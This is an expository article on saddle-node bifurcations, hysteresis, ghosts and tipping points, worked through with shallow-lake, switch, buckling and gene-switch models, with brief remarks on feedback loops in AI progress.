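# Saddle-node bifurcations, hysteresis and tipping points, and whether AI systems have them

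## What is a stable state, and what can a slow outside change do to it?

A saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, is the point at which a slow change in outside conditions removes a stable state of a system. The system then has to move to another stable state, often quickly and often far from the first. The idea is part of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how quantities change over time under fixed rules. Henri Poincaré introduced the word "bifurcation" to the field in 1885. Ecologists now use folds to explain why lakes turn from clear to murky, engineers use them to explain why bent strips snap into a different shape, and climate scientists use them to study whether ocean currents could collapse.

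A fold is one cause of a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small further change sets off a large, self-propelled one. The term "tipping point" is less precise than the mathematics of folds. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) traced the term to studies of racial segregation in American cities in the 1950s, and found that later authors had narrowed its meaning in two incompatible ways.

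People ask whether AI has such thresholds because better AI can help build better AI, and because a society that relies on AI may lose the skills and institutions needed to control it or do without it. If feedback loops like these are strong enough, years of gradual change could end in a sudden change that is hard to reverse.

### States, conditions and equilibria

In a shallow lake, the amount of phosphorus in the water, x, can serve as the state variable, the quantity whose change we want to follow. Phosphorus washes in from the surrounding land at a rate r. This rate is the control parameter, an outside condition that changes slowly compared with x. An equation of the form dx/dt = f(x, r) gives the speed at which x changes, dx/dt, for each combination of x and r.

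A system can shift because its conditions change or because something displaces its state directly, as when a severe winter or a fire kills much of a population. Van Nes and colleagues found that people use "tipping point" for both.

An equilibrium is a value of x at which f is zero, so x stops changing. Whether x stays there in practice depends on whether a small disturbance, ε, grows or shrinks. Close to the equilibrium, the graph of f is almost a straight line, so ε changes at a rate of about sε, where s is the slope of f at the equilibrium. This gives ε(t) ≈ ε(0)e^(st). If s is negative, the disturbance dies out and the equilibrium is stable; if s is positive, the disturbance grows and the equilibrium is unstable. If s is zero, as it is at a fold, the slope does not determine stability.

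LibreTexts' *Fixed Points and Stability* applies this test to dx/dt = x(1 − x), a standard equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. The equilibria are x = 0 and x = 1. The slope of f is 1 − 2x, which is +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. So a few animals in an empty habitat multiply, and a population that fills its habitat recovers from a small loss.

That population has one stable equilibrium. A lake can have two. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, analyse a standard model in which phosphorus flows in, leaves in proportion to the amount present, and returns to the water through recycling inside the lake once its level is high. With their numbers, and with r for the inflow, the rule is

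dx/dt = r − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸).

The last term, the recycling, is close to 0 when x is well below 1 and close to 1 when x is well above 1. At an inflow of r = 0.53, the right-hand side is zero at three values of x.

| Equilibrium | Phosphorus, x | Slope of f | Height in the landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water (stable) | 0.537 | −0.899 | 0.011 |
| Dividing point (unstable) | 0.971 | +1.032 | 0.047 |
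| Murky water (stable) | 1.491 | −0.797 | 0 |

In one unit of time, a small disturbance to the clear lake shrinks to about 41% of its original size, while the same disturbance at the dividing point grows to 2.8 times its original size. Having two stable states at one value of the control parameter is called bistability.

### A ball among valleys and ridges

The last column of the table comes from picturing a ball on a curve whose height at each x is U(x) = −∫f dx. The ball's position is x, and it moves downhill at a speed equal to the steepness of the curve. Valley floors are stable equilibria and ridge tops are unstable ones. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up in that valley. In the lake example, the ridge top is at 0.971, so a lake that starts at 0.95 clears and one that starts at 1.00 turns murky, although the two are nearly alike at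 first.

Small disturbances die out faster in the clear state, as the slopes show, but the clear state is easier to leave. The ball has to climb only 0.036 to get out of the clear valley, compared with 0.047 for the murky one. When Nolting and Abbott added random fluctuations to the inflow in a simulation, the lake switched back and forth between the two states and spent more of its time murky, as the heights would suggest.

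Unlike an ordinary marble, the ball has no momentum. *Climbing Escher's stairs* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer, 2019) compares it to a marble in a very viscous fluid, which creeps down to the valley floor and never swings past it.

A more serious limit is that the landscape picture is exact only for one state variable. With two variables, where dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y), a landscape exists only if ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x, meaning that y acts on x exactly as x acts on y. Real systems almost never meet this condition. Predators and prey don't, because prey increase the number of predators while predators reduce the number of prey. In the classic model the two populations go round in cycles, and a ball tracing such a cycle would have to roll downhill all the way round a closed loop and arrive where it started, which is impossible. Equilibria, stability and basins of attraction still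 make sense with many variables, but the landscape becomes an approximation that is sometimes good and sometimes useless.

### Feedback

The ridge in the lake's landscape exists because of feedback, a process in which a change in a system's state influences further change in that state. Negative feedback counteracts the first change and so restores the system, while positive feedback amplifies the change. The terms don't mean bad and good. In the lake equation, the loss term −x is negative feedback, since a lake with more phosphorus loses more, and the recycling term is positive feedback.

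In real shallow lakes, an important loop runs through the plants on the bottom. Plants make the water less murky, and murky water reduces the plants by blocking light. Both links are negative, but the loop as a whole is positive because fewer plants make the water murkier, which leaves even fewer plants. In general, a loop's sign is the product of the signs of its links, so any loop with an even number of negative links is positive (Kéfi, Holmgren and Scheffer, 2016, *When can positive interactions cause alternative stable states in ecosystems?*). The loop can also help a lake recover, because more plants make the water clearer, which lets more plants grow.

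A system can have two stable states only if it contains positive feedback somewhere. With one variable, the stable states are valleys in the landscape, and there must be a ridge between them where deviations grow, which is positive feedback. The biologist René Thomas conjectured in 1981 that the requirement holds for any number of variables, and *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (Christophe Soulé, 2003) gave a general proof.

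A process that feeds on itself will not necessarily tip. The Thomas–Soulé theorem does not establish when positive feedback is enough, as *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) makes explicit. The strength of the feedback also matters. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a loop gain, g, which is the number of further units of change that come back when one unit goes round the loop. If g is 0.5, one unit brings another half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The total approaches 2, so the feedback only doubles the original change. If g is above 1, every round is larger than the last, and the change grows until something else limits it.

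*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) gives the corresponding condition for models of the lake type, which can have several stable states only if the maximum slope of the recycling curve exceeds the loss rate. The equation above meets this condition, since its loss rate is 1 and the curve's maximum slope is about 2.03. If the exponent is 3 instead of 8, the maximum slope falls to 0.84. The lake still has its positive feedback, but it has no ridge and only one equilibrium at every inflow.

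Abrams and colleagues discuss smartphones, which spread with the help of network feedbacks, since each new user made the phones more useful to others. The world is now locked in to smartphones, but the researchers judge that the spread lacked the sharp threshold of a true tipping point.

### Slow conditions and fast states

Strictly speaking, x has an equilibrium only while r is constant, and outside conditions seldom are. The idea still works if r changes much more slowly than x recovers from disturbances, which is called a separation of timescales. x then settles near its equilibrium before r has changed much, and stays near it as r continues to change.

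Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) show in *Tipping points in open systems* that a system lags behind a steadily moving equilibrium by roughly the equilibrium's speed divided by the system's recovery rate. The clear lake recovers at a rate of 0.899. If the inflow rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the equilibrium moves at about 0.011 and the phosphorus level trails it by about 0.012, which is too small a gap to notice in lake measurements.

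*A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) makes this more rigorous by treating the parameter as a second variable that changes at a very small rate. By Fenichel's theorem, the system can then stay within a distance of its equilibrium proportional to that rate. The theorem applies only where the slope of f is clearly different from zero. It does not apply at a fold, where a system that has slowly followed its equilibrium for a long time suddenly leaves it.

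Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason why a real system should have this separation. If conditions change too fast, the state may fall so far behind that it ends up in the wrong basin, even without a fold.

### Three responses to a smooth change

Scheffer and colleagues distinguish three ways the state may respond to a smooth change in the outside condition, assuming the separation holds. The controls of an ordinary electric light can illustrate all three.

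With a good dimmer, equal turns of the knob change the brightness by roughly equal amounts. A bad dimmer may do nearly all its brightening within a few degrees of turn. That response is steep but reversible, because each knob position has exactly one brightness, and turning the knob back dims the light along the same path.

A rocker switch responds in a fundamentally different way. Suppose a finger presses it with very slowly increasing force. The force is the control parameter, and the angle of the rocker is the state variable. At first, the rocker tilts only slightly as the force builds up. Eventually it can no longer rest in the "off" position, and it snaps over. The light stays on after the finger is removed.

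Gomez, Moulton and Vella (2016), in *Critical slowing down in purely elastic 'snap-through' instabilities*, examined the same kind of jump in thin strips of plastic and steel. They clamped one end of a strip level and the other at an angle, with the ends pushed towards each other so that the strip bowed into an arch. This arrangement lets the arch rest in either of two shapes. Slowly drawing the ends apart again eventually destroys one of them, the inverted arch. For a plastic strip 240 millimetres long, the inverted arch could exist only while the ends were at least 10.41 millimetres closer together than in the flat strip. When the difference fell below that, the strip snapped through to the other shape and vibrated around it for a while, because a strip, unlike the ball in the landscape, has momentum.

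In the lake equation, all three responses come from changing nothing but the recycling term.

- Without recycling, the equilibrium value of x simply equals the inflow, and the lake follows the inflow step by step.
- With an exponent of 3, raising the inflow from 0.39 to 0.50 doubles the phosphorus level, from 0.5 to 1.0. Lowering the inflow again brings the level back down through the same values.
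- With an exponent of 8, the clear state lasts until the inflow reaches about 0.66, when x is about 0.77. Just beyond that it no longer exists, and x climbs to about 1.64 without finding anywhere to rest in between. Bringing the inflow back to 0.65 does not return the lake to clear water.

Kéfi and colleagues describe the same progression for ecosystems in general, as positive feedback goes from absent to weak to strong. Real lakes also differ in this way. According to Scheffer and colleagues, deeper lakes may respond smoothly to added nutrients, whereas shallow ones can change abruptly, often after the water has hardly changed for a long time.

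## How does a stable state vanish at a saddle-node bifurcation?

The lake's clear state ends at an inflow of about 0.66. Close to that point the lake equation behaves almost exactly like a much simpler one:

dx/dt = r + x².

Mathematicians call this the normal form of the fold, because changing the units and zero points turns any ordinary fold into it. Here r is the control parameter's distance from the threshold, negative before it and positive after it, and x is the state's distance from the point where the equilibrium disappears. Some textbooks write r − x² instead, which is the same equation with the signs of r and x reversed.

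### Two equilibria, then none

Equilibria occur where r + x² = 0, or x² = −r. If r is negative, this has two solutions, x = −√(−r) and x = +√(−r). The slope of r + x² is 2x, so it is −2√(−r) at the lower equilibrium, which is stable, and +2√(−r) at the upper one, which is unstable. As r rises, the two equilibria approach each other and meet at x = 0 when r reaches zero. For positive r there is no equilibrium, since x² cannot be negative.

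After a small disturbance, the system recovers at a rate of 2√(−r), the size of the slope at the stable equilibrium. In the picture of the ball among valleys, the landscape is U(x) = −rx − x³/3, and the ridge is (4/3)(−r)^(3/2) above the valley floor.

| r | Stable x | Unstable x | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Height of the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
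| −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0013 |

Because of the square root, most of the slowing comes late. When r has gone three-quarters of the way from −1 to 0, the system still recovers at half its original rate. At 99% of the way, where r = −0.01, it recovers at a tenth of that rate. Researchers try to use this slowing as a warning before a system tips. The ridge sinks much faster and has lost 99.9% of its height by r = −0.01.

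At r = 0, the remaining equilibrium is stable only from below. A state below zero rises towards it, and a state above zero moves away. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) therefore describes the point as having inherited half a basin of attraction from the stable equilibrium. The approach from below is slow. A state that starts at x = −1 follows x = −1/(1 + t), so it takes 9 units of time to get within 0.1 of the equilibrium and 99 to get within 0.01.

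### What makes a fold

For a general rule dx/dt = f(x, r), a fold occurs where four things hold together:

- f = 0, so that x is an equilibrium.
- The slope of f in x is zero.
- The curvature of f in x (its second derivative) is not zero.
- The slope of f in r is not zero.

The lake equation meets all four conditions at x = 0.768 and an inflow of 0.660, where the second derivative with respect to x is about 6.9 and the derivative with respect to the inflow is 1.

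The slope in x has to be zero because otherwise a small change Δr in the parameter only moves the equilibrium, by about −Δr × (slope in r)/(slope in x). The curvature has to be nonzero so that the graph of f bends away from zero in the same direction on both sides of the equilibrium. A small change in r can then move all the nearby part of the graph off zero. The equation dx/dt = r − x³ has no such bend at x = 0, and its one stable equilibrium, the cube root of r, exists for every r. The slope in r has to be nonzero so that changing r moves f up or down.

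According to *Saddle-node bifurcation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a smooth rule that meets these conditions behaves like the normal form near the fold. The match is good only in a small region, which Rosales (2004), in *Bifurcations*, specifies as x below some small number ε and r below ε². There the two terms of the normal form are about ε² in size, and the terms it omits are about ε³ or smaller.

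In the lake, the approximation is

dx/dt ≈ (inflow − 0.660) + 3.44 (x − 0.768)².

At an inflow of 0.65, the square-root law predicts a recovery rate of 0.37, and the full equation gives 0.35. At 0.53, the inflow in the earlier table, it predicts 1.34, but the true rate is 0.90. The law is accurate only near the threshold, so fitting it to a lake far from the threshold would give the wrong answer.

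### Why one parameter is enough

The first two conditions are equations in two unknowns, x and r. Such a pair ordinarily has solutions at isolated points, so someone who varies a single parameter can expect to run into a fold without adjusting anything else. The other two conditions only require certain numbers to be nonzero, which they are unless something forces them to vanish. *Introduction to bifurcation theory* (Crawford, 1991) describes the fold as having codimension one, meaning that it occurs robustly in systems with one parameter. Ximera, Ohio State University's online textbook, calls folds the simplest steady-state bifurcations and the most likely to occur.

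Robustness here means that a small change to the equation moves the fold without removing it. If the lake loses phosphorus at a rate of 1.02 instead of 1, the clear state vanishes at an inflow of 0.675 instead of 0.660. Rosales proves this robustness for smooth perturbations and shows how it can fail without the fourth condition. The equation dx/dt = r² + x² has an equilibrium only at x = 0 when r = 0, and adding even 10⁻³⁰ to the right-hand side removes it. Finding such a point in a model is therefore no reason to expect one in a real system.

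### Crossings and forks

A stable state can also lose its stability without disappearing. In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria cross and exchange stability. The normal form is

dx/dt = rx − x²,

where x could be a population and r its growth rate while animals are scarce. The equilibria are x = 0 and x = r, with slopes of r and −r. When r is negative, the empty habitat is stable. When r is positive, a population of size r is. If conditions worsen slowly, the population dwindles to nothing without a jump, and if they improve again a few survivors or newcomers can bring it back to its old size.

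At the crossing point the slope in r equals x, which is zero, so the fourth condition fails. This happens because there are no births without animals, which constrains x = 0 to be an equilibrium for every r. Crawford and Rosales both assume that some equilibrium survives the bifurcation, and Rosales notes that transcritical bifurcations are fragile without such an assumption. But where the constraint has a real cause, they are as typical as folds. Saputra, van Veen and Quispel (2010), in *The saddle-node–transcritical bifurcation in a population model with constant rate harvesting*, found both folds and transcritical bifurcations in a model of interacting species. Each needed only one parameter, because some of the equilibria lie on a line that the system cannot leave.

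A small imperfection, h, breaks the constraint:

dx/dt = rx − x² + h.

The equilibria are now x = (r ± √(r² + 4h))/2. Suppose h is 0.01, so that a few animals keep arriving from elsewhere. The number under the root is then positive for every r, so the two equilibria never meet. As r falls, the population shrinks to 0.1 at r = 0 and continues to shrink below that, without a bifurcation.

Now suppose that h is −0.01, because hunters take a constant number of animals. The number under the root is negative whenever r lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so that range has no equilibria, and there is a fold at each end of it. (The fold at −0.2 involves negative populations and has no biological meaning.) As r falls to 0.2, the population shrinks to 0.1. If r falls any further, the equilibrium vanishes and the hunters drive the population to zero.

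The sign of a term as small as 0.01 thus determines whether the population declines gradually or collapses. The collapse comes at r = 2√(−h), so the threshold shrinks only with the square root of the hunting term. If the hunters take a hundred times fewer animals, the threshold falls only tenfold, to r = 0.02. A model may therefore have a smooth threshold only because the modeller left out a small term.

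The pitchfork bifurcation needs a symmetry. A perfectly straight ruler pressed at both ends stays straight at first, then bows left or right. With x as the sideways displacement and r as the excess pressure, the normal form is dx/dt = rx − x³. The straight shape, x = 0, is stable for negative r and unstable for positive r, where two new stable shapes exist at x = ±√r. Left and right are equivalent, so reversing the sign of x must reverse the sign of f. The curvature of f in x and its slope in r are therefore both zero at the bifurcation.

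Every ruler is slightly bent. If the bend adds 0.002 to the right-hand side, the ruler bows further to its preferred side as the pressure grows, without any bifurcation on that path. The opposite shape becomes possible only at r = 0.03, where it appears at a fold together with an unstable equilibrium. Crawford describes folds as the behaviour to expect under such perturbations. *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2016) attributes the important role of folds in biology to this robustness.

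### The ghost

A saddle-node bifurcation leaves no equilibria nearby on one side of the threshold, whereas transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations have equilibria on both sides. Even after the equilibria vanish, the system can linger where they used to be. For small positive r, the speed r + x² is never zero, but near x = 0 it is close to r, so a system that arrives there slows almost to a standstill before it moves on. Mathematicians call this region a bottleneck, or the ghost of the vanished equilibrium.

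The time it takes to pass the ghost follows from adding up dx divided by the speed over the whole line:

T = ∫ dx/(r + x²) = (1/√r) ∫ du/(1 + u²) = π/√r.

The middle step substitutes x = √r·u, and the last integral, from minus infinity to plus infinity, equals π. The passage takes about 31 units of time at r = 0.01 and about 314 at r = 0.0001, so bringing the parameter a hundred times closer to the threshold makes the passage ten times longer.

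Starting at minus infinity hardly affects the result. Going from x = −1 to x = 1 takes 2·arctan(1/√r)/√r, which is 29.4 units of time at r = 0.01 and 312 at r = 0.0001. The stretches before x = −1 and after x = 1 together add only about 2 units. Half of the total time passes while x is between −√r and √r.

For the lake, the formula becomes π/√(3.44 × excess inflow). An inflow 0.01 above the threshold gives a delay of about 17 time units, and one 0.0001 above it gives about 170. By comparison, at an inflow of 0.53 the lake recovers from most of a small disturbance in one time unit. Someone measuring the lake during the delay would find clear water that hardly changed, and could easily conclude that the inflow was safe.

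*Bottlenecking phenomenon near a saddle-node remnant in a Duffing oscillator* (Trickey and Virgin, 1998) confirmed the inverse square-root law in an electronic circuit. Koch and Nandan also cite growing evidence for ghosts in shallow lakes, nerve cells and other cells, though behaviour consistent with a ghost is weaker evidence than a measured scaling law.

The law depends on the conditions for a fold, and *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) extends the analysis to cases where those conditions fail. For example, if the curvature is zero and the rule is dx/dt = r + x⁴, the same substitution gives a delay of about 2.22/r^(3/4), or roughly 2,200 units at r = 0.0001 instead of 314. The law also leaves out noise. *Semiclassical theory explains stochastic ghosts scaling* (Sardanyés, 2022) examines how random fluctuations change it.

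Inertia also changes the exponent. In a system with inertia and little friction, r + x² is an acceleration instead of a speed. Near the ghost, the acceleration is about r and the distance to cover is about √r. Distance grows as acceleration times time squared, so the time is proportional to r^(−1/4). Moving the parameter a hundred times closer to the threshold makes the delay only about 3.2 times longer.

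Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Black Holes Trapped by Ghosts*, found this exponent in simulations of black holes that carry a hypothetical extra field. They sent in a pulse of matter that made the black hole too heavy for any equilibrium with the field. When the pulse was 2% stronger than the threshold, the black hole kept the field for hundreds of time units before losing it, but at three times the threshold it lost the field promptly. The square-root scaling can reappear in materials with internal friction. *Dynamics of viscoelastic snap-through* (2018) reports it in computed snapping times for a truss that creeps under load, if the truss was first held down long enough.

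### A run to infinity, and where it really ends

For positive r the normal form has an exact solution, which Zheng, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns*, write as

x(t) = √r tan(√r t − π/2).

This solution starts at minus infinity at t = 0 and reaches plus infinity at t = π/√r. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Here, once x is large, the speed is nearly x², so the relative growth rate is nearly x and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes about half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. Some models of AI progress contain the same kind of blow-up, where it is called a singularity.

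The infinity is an artefact of using the normal form where it doesn't apply. The approximation keeps only the terms that matter near x = 0, and it usually becomes useless long before x is large. In the full lake equation, phosphorus stops rising at the murky equilibrium, where x = 1.64, because recycling cannot exceed its maximum of 1. The normal form predicts that phosphorus is still rising there at a speed of about 2.6.

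Adding one term to the rule can give the system a place to stop. The rule dx/dt = r + x² − cx³, with c positive, has the same fold at x = 0 and the same ghost when r is small, but it also has a stable equilibrium near x = 1/c. If c is 1, the system jumps to about 1, and if c is 0.01, it jumps to about 100. An observer therefore cannot tell how far the system will go from measurements near the fold, however exact, and needs to know what limits the growth far from it.

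### Many variables, and the name

Real systems have many variables, but at an ordinary fold only one direction of motion loses its restoring force. Take the two-variable system

dx/dt = r + x², dy/dt = −y.

At r = −0.01, disturbances to y die out at a rate of 1 and disturbances to x at a rate of 0.2. After 3 units of time, about 5% of a disturbance to y remains, compared with 55% of a disturbance to x. The system has nearly settled onto the line y = 0, and what happens next depends on x alone. The centre manifold theorem generalises this to any number of variables. Near a fold, the slow motion follows the one-variable equation along a curve, which may be bent, and the fold conditions apply along that curve. The curve's direction need not match any single measured quantity, and in a lake it might combine phosphorus, plants and fish.

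Koch and Nandan show that a point where two directions lose their restoring force at once has codimension two, so someone varying a single parameter would not normally reach it.

The two-variable case also explains the name. Near (−√(−r), 0), the system moves towards the point along both x and y, and mathematicians call such a point a stable node. Near (√(−r), 0), the system moves towards the point along y but away from it along x. This point is called a saddle because a ball on a horse's saddle similarly rolls towards the middle from the front or back and off at the sides. The saddle and the node meet at the bifurcation. The bifurcation is also called a fold because the graph of the equilibria against r is a parabola that turns back on itself at r = 0.

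Crawford points out that in systems with more than one variable, the two equilibria that meet may both be unstable. The mathematics is the same, but no stable state disappears, so a system resting at another equilibrium would not jump.

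## Why does undoing the change often fail to undo the jump?

The lake's clear state disappears at a fold when the inflow of phosphorus rises to 0.660, and its murky state disappears at another fold when the inflow falls to 0.389. At any inflow between the two folds, both states are stable and the lake stays in the one it already occupies. Restoring clear water therefore requires cutting the inflow to 41% below the level at which the lake tipped.

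Undoing the change can fail to undo the jump because the jump itself increased the lake's supply of phosphorus. Recycling adds about 0.11 units per unit of time just before tipping and about 0.98 in the murky state. Returning the inflow to its old value leaves that extra supply in place.

This dependence of the present state on history is called hysteresis. It requires two folds, so the normal form in the previous section, which has only one, cannot produce it. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) describes how a pair of folds marks the ends of the range in which a system is bistable.

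### The loop, step by step

A cubic equation is about the simplest that has such a pair:

dx/dt = λ + x − x³.

Here λ is the control parameter. The term x is positive feedback, and −x³ is negative feedback that is stronger when x is far from zero. The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x², which is zero at x = ±1/√3, or about ±0.577. These two points are equilibria when λ = ±2/√27, or about ±0.385, so the folds occur at those values of λ.

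Suppose λ starts at −0.5 and rises very slowly. At first the only equilibrium is at x = −1.19. This equilibrium rises to −0.58 by the time λ reaches 0.385, the first fold, where it disappears. The only equilibrium left is at 1.15, and x climbs to it. If λ then falls, x stays on the upper branch until λ reaches −0.385. There the upper equilibrium, which has fallen to 0.58, disappears, and x drops to −1.15.

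| λ | x while λ rises | x while λ falls | Dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 | none |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | none |

On a graph of x against λ, the two paths and the two jumps form a closed curve called the hysteresis loop. For values of λ between the two jumps, λ alone does not determine x.

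In the picture of the ball among valleys, raising λ tilts the landscape towards the upper valley. At λ = 0.3 the ridge is only 0.025 above the lower valley but 0.62 above the upper one. A ball in the lower valley stays there even though the upper valley is much deeper. After the jump, if λ is lowered again, the ball likewise stays in the upper valley even when the lower one has become deeper.

The cubic's two thresholds are mirror images, but this is peculiar to that equation. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, also model the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers. An outbreak starts when the number of insects the forest can support rises to 9.93 in the model's units, and it ends only when that number falls to 6.45.

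### Weaker feedback closes the loop

A second parameter, a, can set the strength of the positive feedback:

dx/dt = λ + ax − x³.

The slope is now a − 3x², which is zero at x = ±√(a/3). Putting these values back into the equation gives folds at λ = ±2(a/3)^(3/2). The jump at each fold has length √(3a).

| a | Folds | Distance between folds | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.385 | 0.770 | 1.73 |
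| 0.5 | ±0.136 | 0.272 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | ±0.012 | 0.024 | 0.55 |
| 0 | both at 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds approach each other much faster than the jump shrinks. At a = 0.1, the jump is still about a third of its original size, but the thresholds are only 3% as far apart as they were. So a system can make a visible jump and still be easy to bring back.

At a = 0 the two folds merge. Mathematicians call this point a cusp because the curves that mark the folds on a map of a and λ meet there in a sharp point. When a is negative, the slope is negative everywhere, so every λ has exactly one equilibrium. x can still respond steeply to λ (at a = −0.1, it changes ten times as much as λ near λ = 0), but it retraces its path when λ goes back.

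Someone who can change a as well as λ can avoid the jump by going round the cusp. Suppose the system starts in the upper state, at x = 1.05, with λ = 0.1 and a = 1. Lowering a to −1 brings x smoothly down to 0.10. Lowering λ to −0.1 then takes x to −0.10, and raising a back to 1 takes x to −1.05. The system has moved from the upper state to the lower one without crossing a fold, and λ never came near −0.385.

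### Four responses that are easy to confuse

A graph that rises steeply, or that has different paths up and down, can come from four different situations.

| Response | Very slow sweep up and back | After the parameter returns to its old value |
|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | one path | the old state returns |
| Loop with a return threshold | two paths | the new state stays until the parameter passes the second threshold |
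| One-way jump | no way back in the reachable range | the new state stays |
| Lag | two paths that merge as the sweep slows | the old state returns after a wait |

The strength of the feedback alone can decide among the first three. A biochemical switch that del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues (2024), in *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks*, describe makes this easy to calculate. A stimulus s activates a molecule, and active molecules promote the activation of others with strength f. With the paper's numbers, the active share A follows

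dA/dt = s(1 − A) + f(1 − A)A⁵/(1 + A⁵) − 0.01A.

If the feedback strength f is below about 0.112, each stimulus s has one equilibrium, so the response can be steep but does not jump. At f = 0.15, the value in the paper, the molecule switches on when s reaches about 0.0055 and off when s falls to about 0.0012. If f exceeds about 0.156, only 4% above the paper's value, the "off" threshold lies below zero. A stimulus cannot be negative, so the switch becomes one-way and the molecule stays on even when the stimulus is gone.

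When reversing the change that caused a jump can't undo it, changing something else may. Morris, in *What is Hysteresis?*, gives the example of two genes in a bacterium that repress each other. A chemical flips the pair from one state to the other at a concentration of 40 micromolar, but in the model, flipping it back would require a concentration of about −1 micromolar, which is impossible. Biologists instead flip the genes back by warming the bacteria, which inactivates one of the genes' proteins.

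Lakes show the same range of behaviour. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, distinguish lakes that recover when people reduce the phosphorus inflow, lakes that need extremely low inflows for a long time, and lakes that reduced inflow alone cannot restore. In the lake equation, the murky state can persist even at zero inflow if the loss rate is lowered from 1 to below about 0.69. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* uses a lake model of this irreversible kind. At zero inflow, the model's dividing point is the phosphorus level beyond which the lake cannot clear.

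### Lag without hysteresis

The fourth case needs no second stable state. The rule dx/dt = λ − x has a single equilibrium, x = λ, and x takes time to reach it. Suppose λ = sin(0.1t). Then x is −0.099 when λ rises through zero and 0.099 when λ falls through zero, so the graph of x against λ is a loop. If λ oscillates ten times more slowly, the gap between those two values of x and the loop's area both shrink about tenfold.

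Hysteresis can be mistaken for a slow response because of its name, which Morris traces to an 1885 paper by the physicist James Alfred Ewing, who took it from a Greek verb for lagging behind. Ewing had noticed that the lag in his stretched wires hardly depended on how fast he changed the load and did not fade while he held the load constant. Both observations are still good tests for hysteresis.

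Berglund and Kunz (1998), in *Memory Effects and Scaling Laws in Slowly Driven Systems*, worked out what happens to the cubic's loop when λ follows a slow sine wave between −1 and 1:

- At a = −1, where there is no bistability, the loop's area shrinks in proportion to the speed of the sweep.
- At a = 0, the cusp, it shrinks as the speed to the power 4/5, so the loop still vanishes, only more slowly.
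- At a = 1, it approaches 3/2, the area of the loop in the first table. Only the excess over 3/2 shrinks, as the speed to the power 2/3.

Most of that excess arises because the system stays near where the equilibrium used to be while λ keeps moving. If λ rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the jump comes about 0.02 past the fold. If it rises eight times more slowly, the jump comes about 0.005 past it. An experimenter can therefore sweep λ at several speeds and estimate the area at zero speed. *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026) cites experiments and simulations of magnets, optical devices, clouds of cold atoms and other systems that fit this pattern of a fixed area plus a power of the sweep rate. How temperature alters the pattern was still poorly understood.

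Rabbah and Chow (2020), in *The Impact of Equilibria on the Shape of Hysteresis Loops*, count a loop as hysteresis only if it remains as the frequency of the input goes to zero. The cubic meets this condition, and so does dx/dt = λ, which describes a tank that fills when λ is positive and drains when it is negative. Rabbah and Chow accept the tank as hysteretic, but Morris does not. Morris requires several stable equilibria and a system that settles much faster than the input changes. Morris's definition is more useful for questions about tipping, since the tank has no threshold.

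The test can also fail in the other direction. Morris notes that a magnet's loop can collapse to a single curve if the field changes slowly enough. Heat makes parts of the magnet flip at random, so given enough time the magnet can leave a state that is still stable.

Sweeping a parameter in only one direction can miss equilibria. An upward sweep of the cubic, for example, would never reveal that the upper state exists below λ = 0.385. Berglund (1998), in *Hysteresis in Adiabatic Dynamical Systems*, notes the temptation to turn an experiment's knob slowly and treat the result as the full set of equilibria. The reliable procedure is to fix the parameter, start the system from several different states, let each run settle, and then repeat at the next value.

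*The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* cites a review of 35 cases in which people reduced the phosphorus flowing into lakes. Most of the lakes took 10 to 15 years to reach a new steady state, mainly because phosphorus already in the lake kept returning to the water. The paper calls this delay "hysteresis", but a delay alone shows only that the lake responds slowly. Five years after the inflow is reduced, a lake that is still recovering could look the same as one stuck in its murky state.

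The same doubt applies to *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* (Garnier, Hulot and Petchey, 2020). The researchers warmed and then cooled jars of microbes and found larger loops where the feedback through oxygen was stronger. This agrees with the theory, but they changed the temperature at only one speed, so the loops may be partly or wholly due to lag.

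### A circuit with two thresholds by design

Engineers sometimes want hysteresis. A thermostat with a single switching temperature would turn the heating on and off repeatedly whenever the room was near that temperature. Electronic circuits have the same problem when a noisy voltage is near a threshold, and engineers call this repeated switching chatter.

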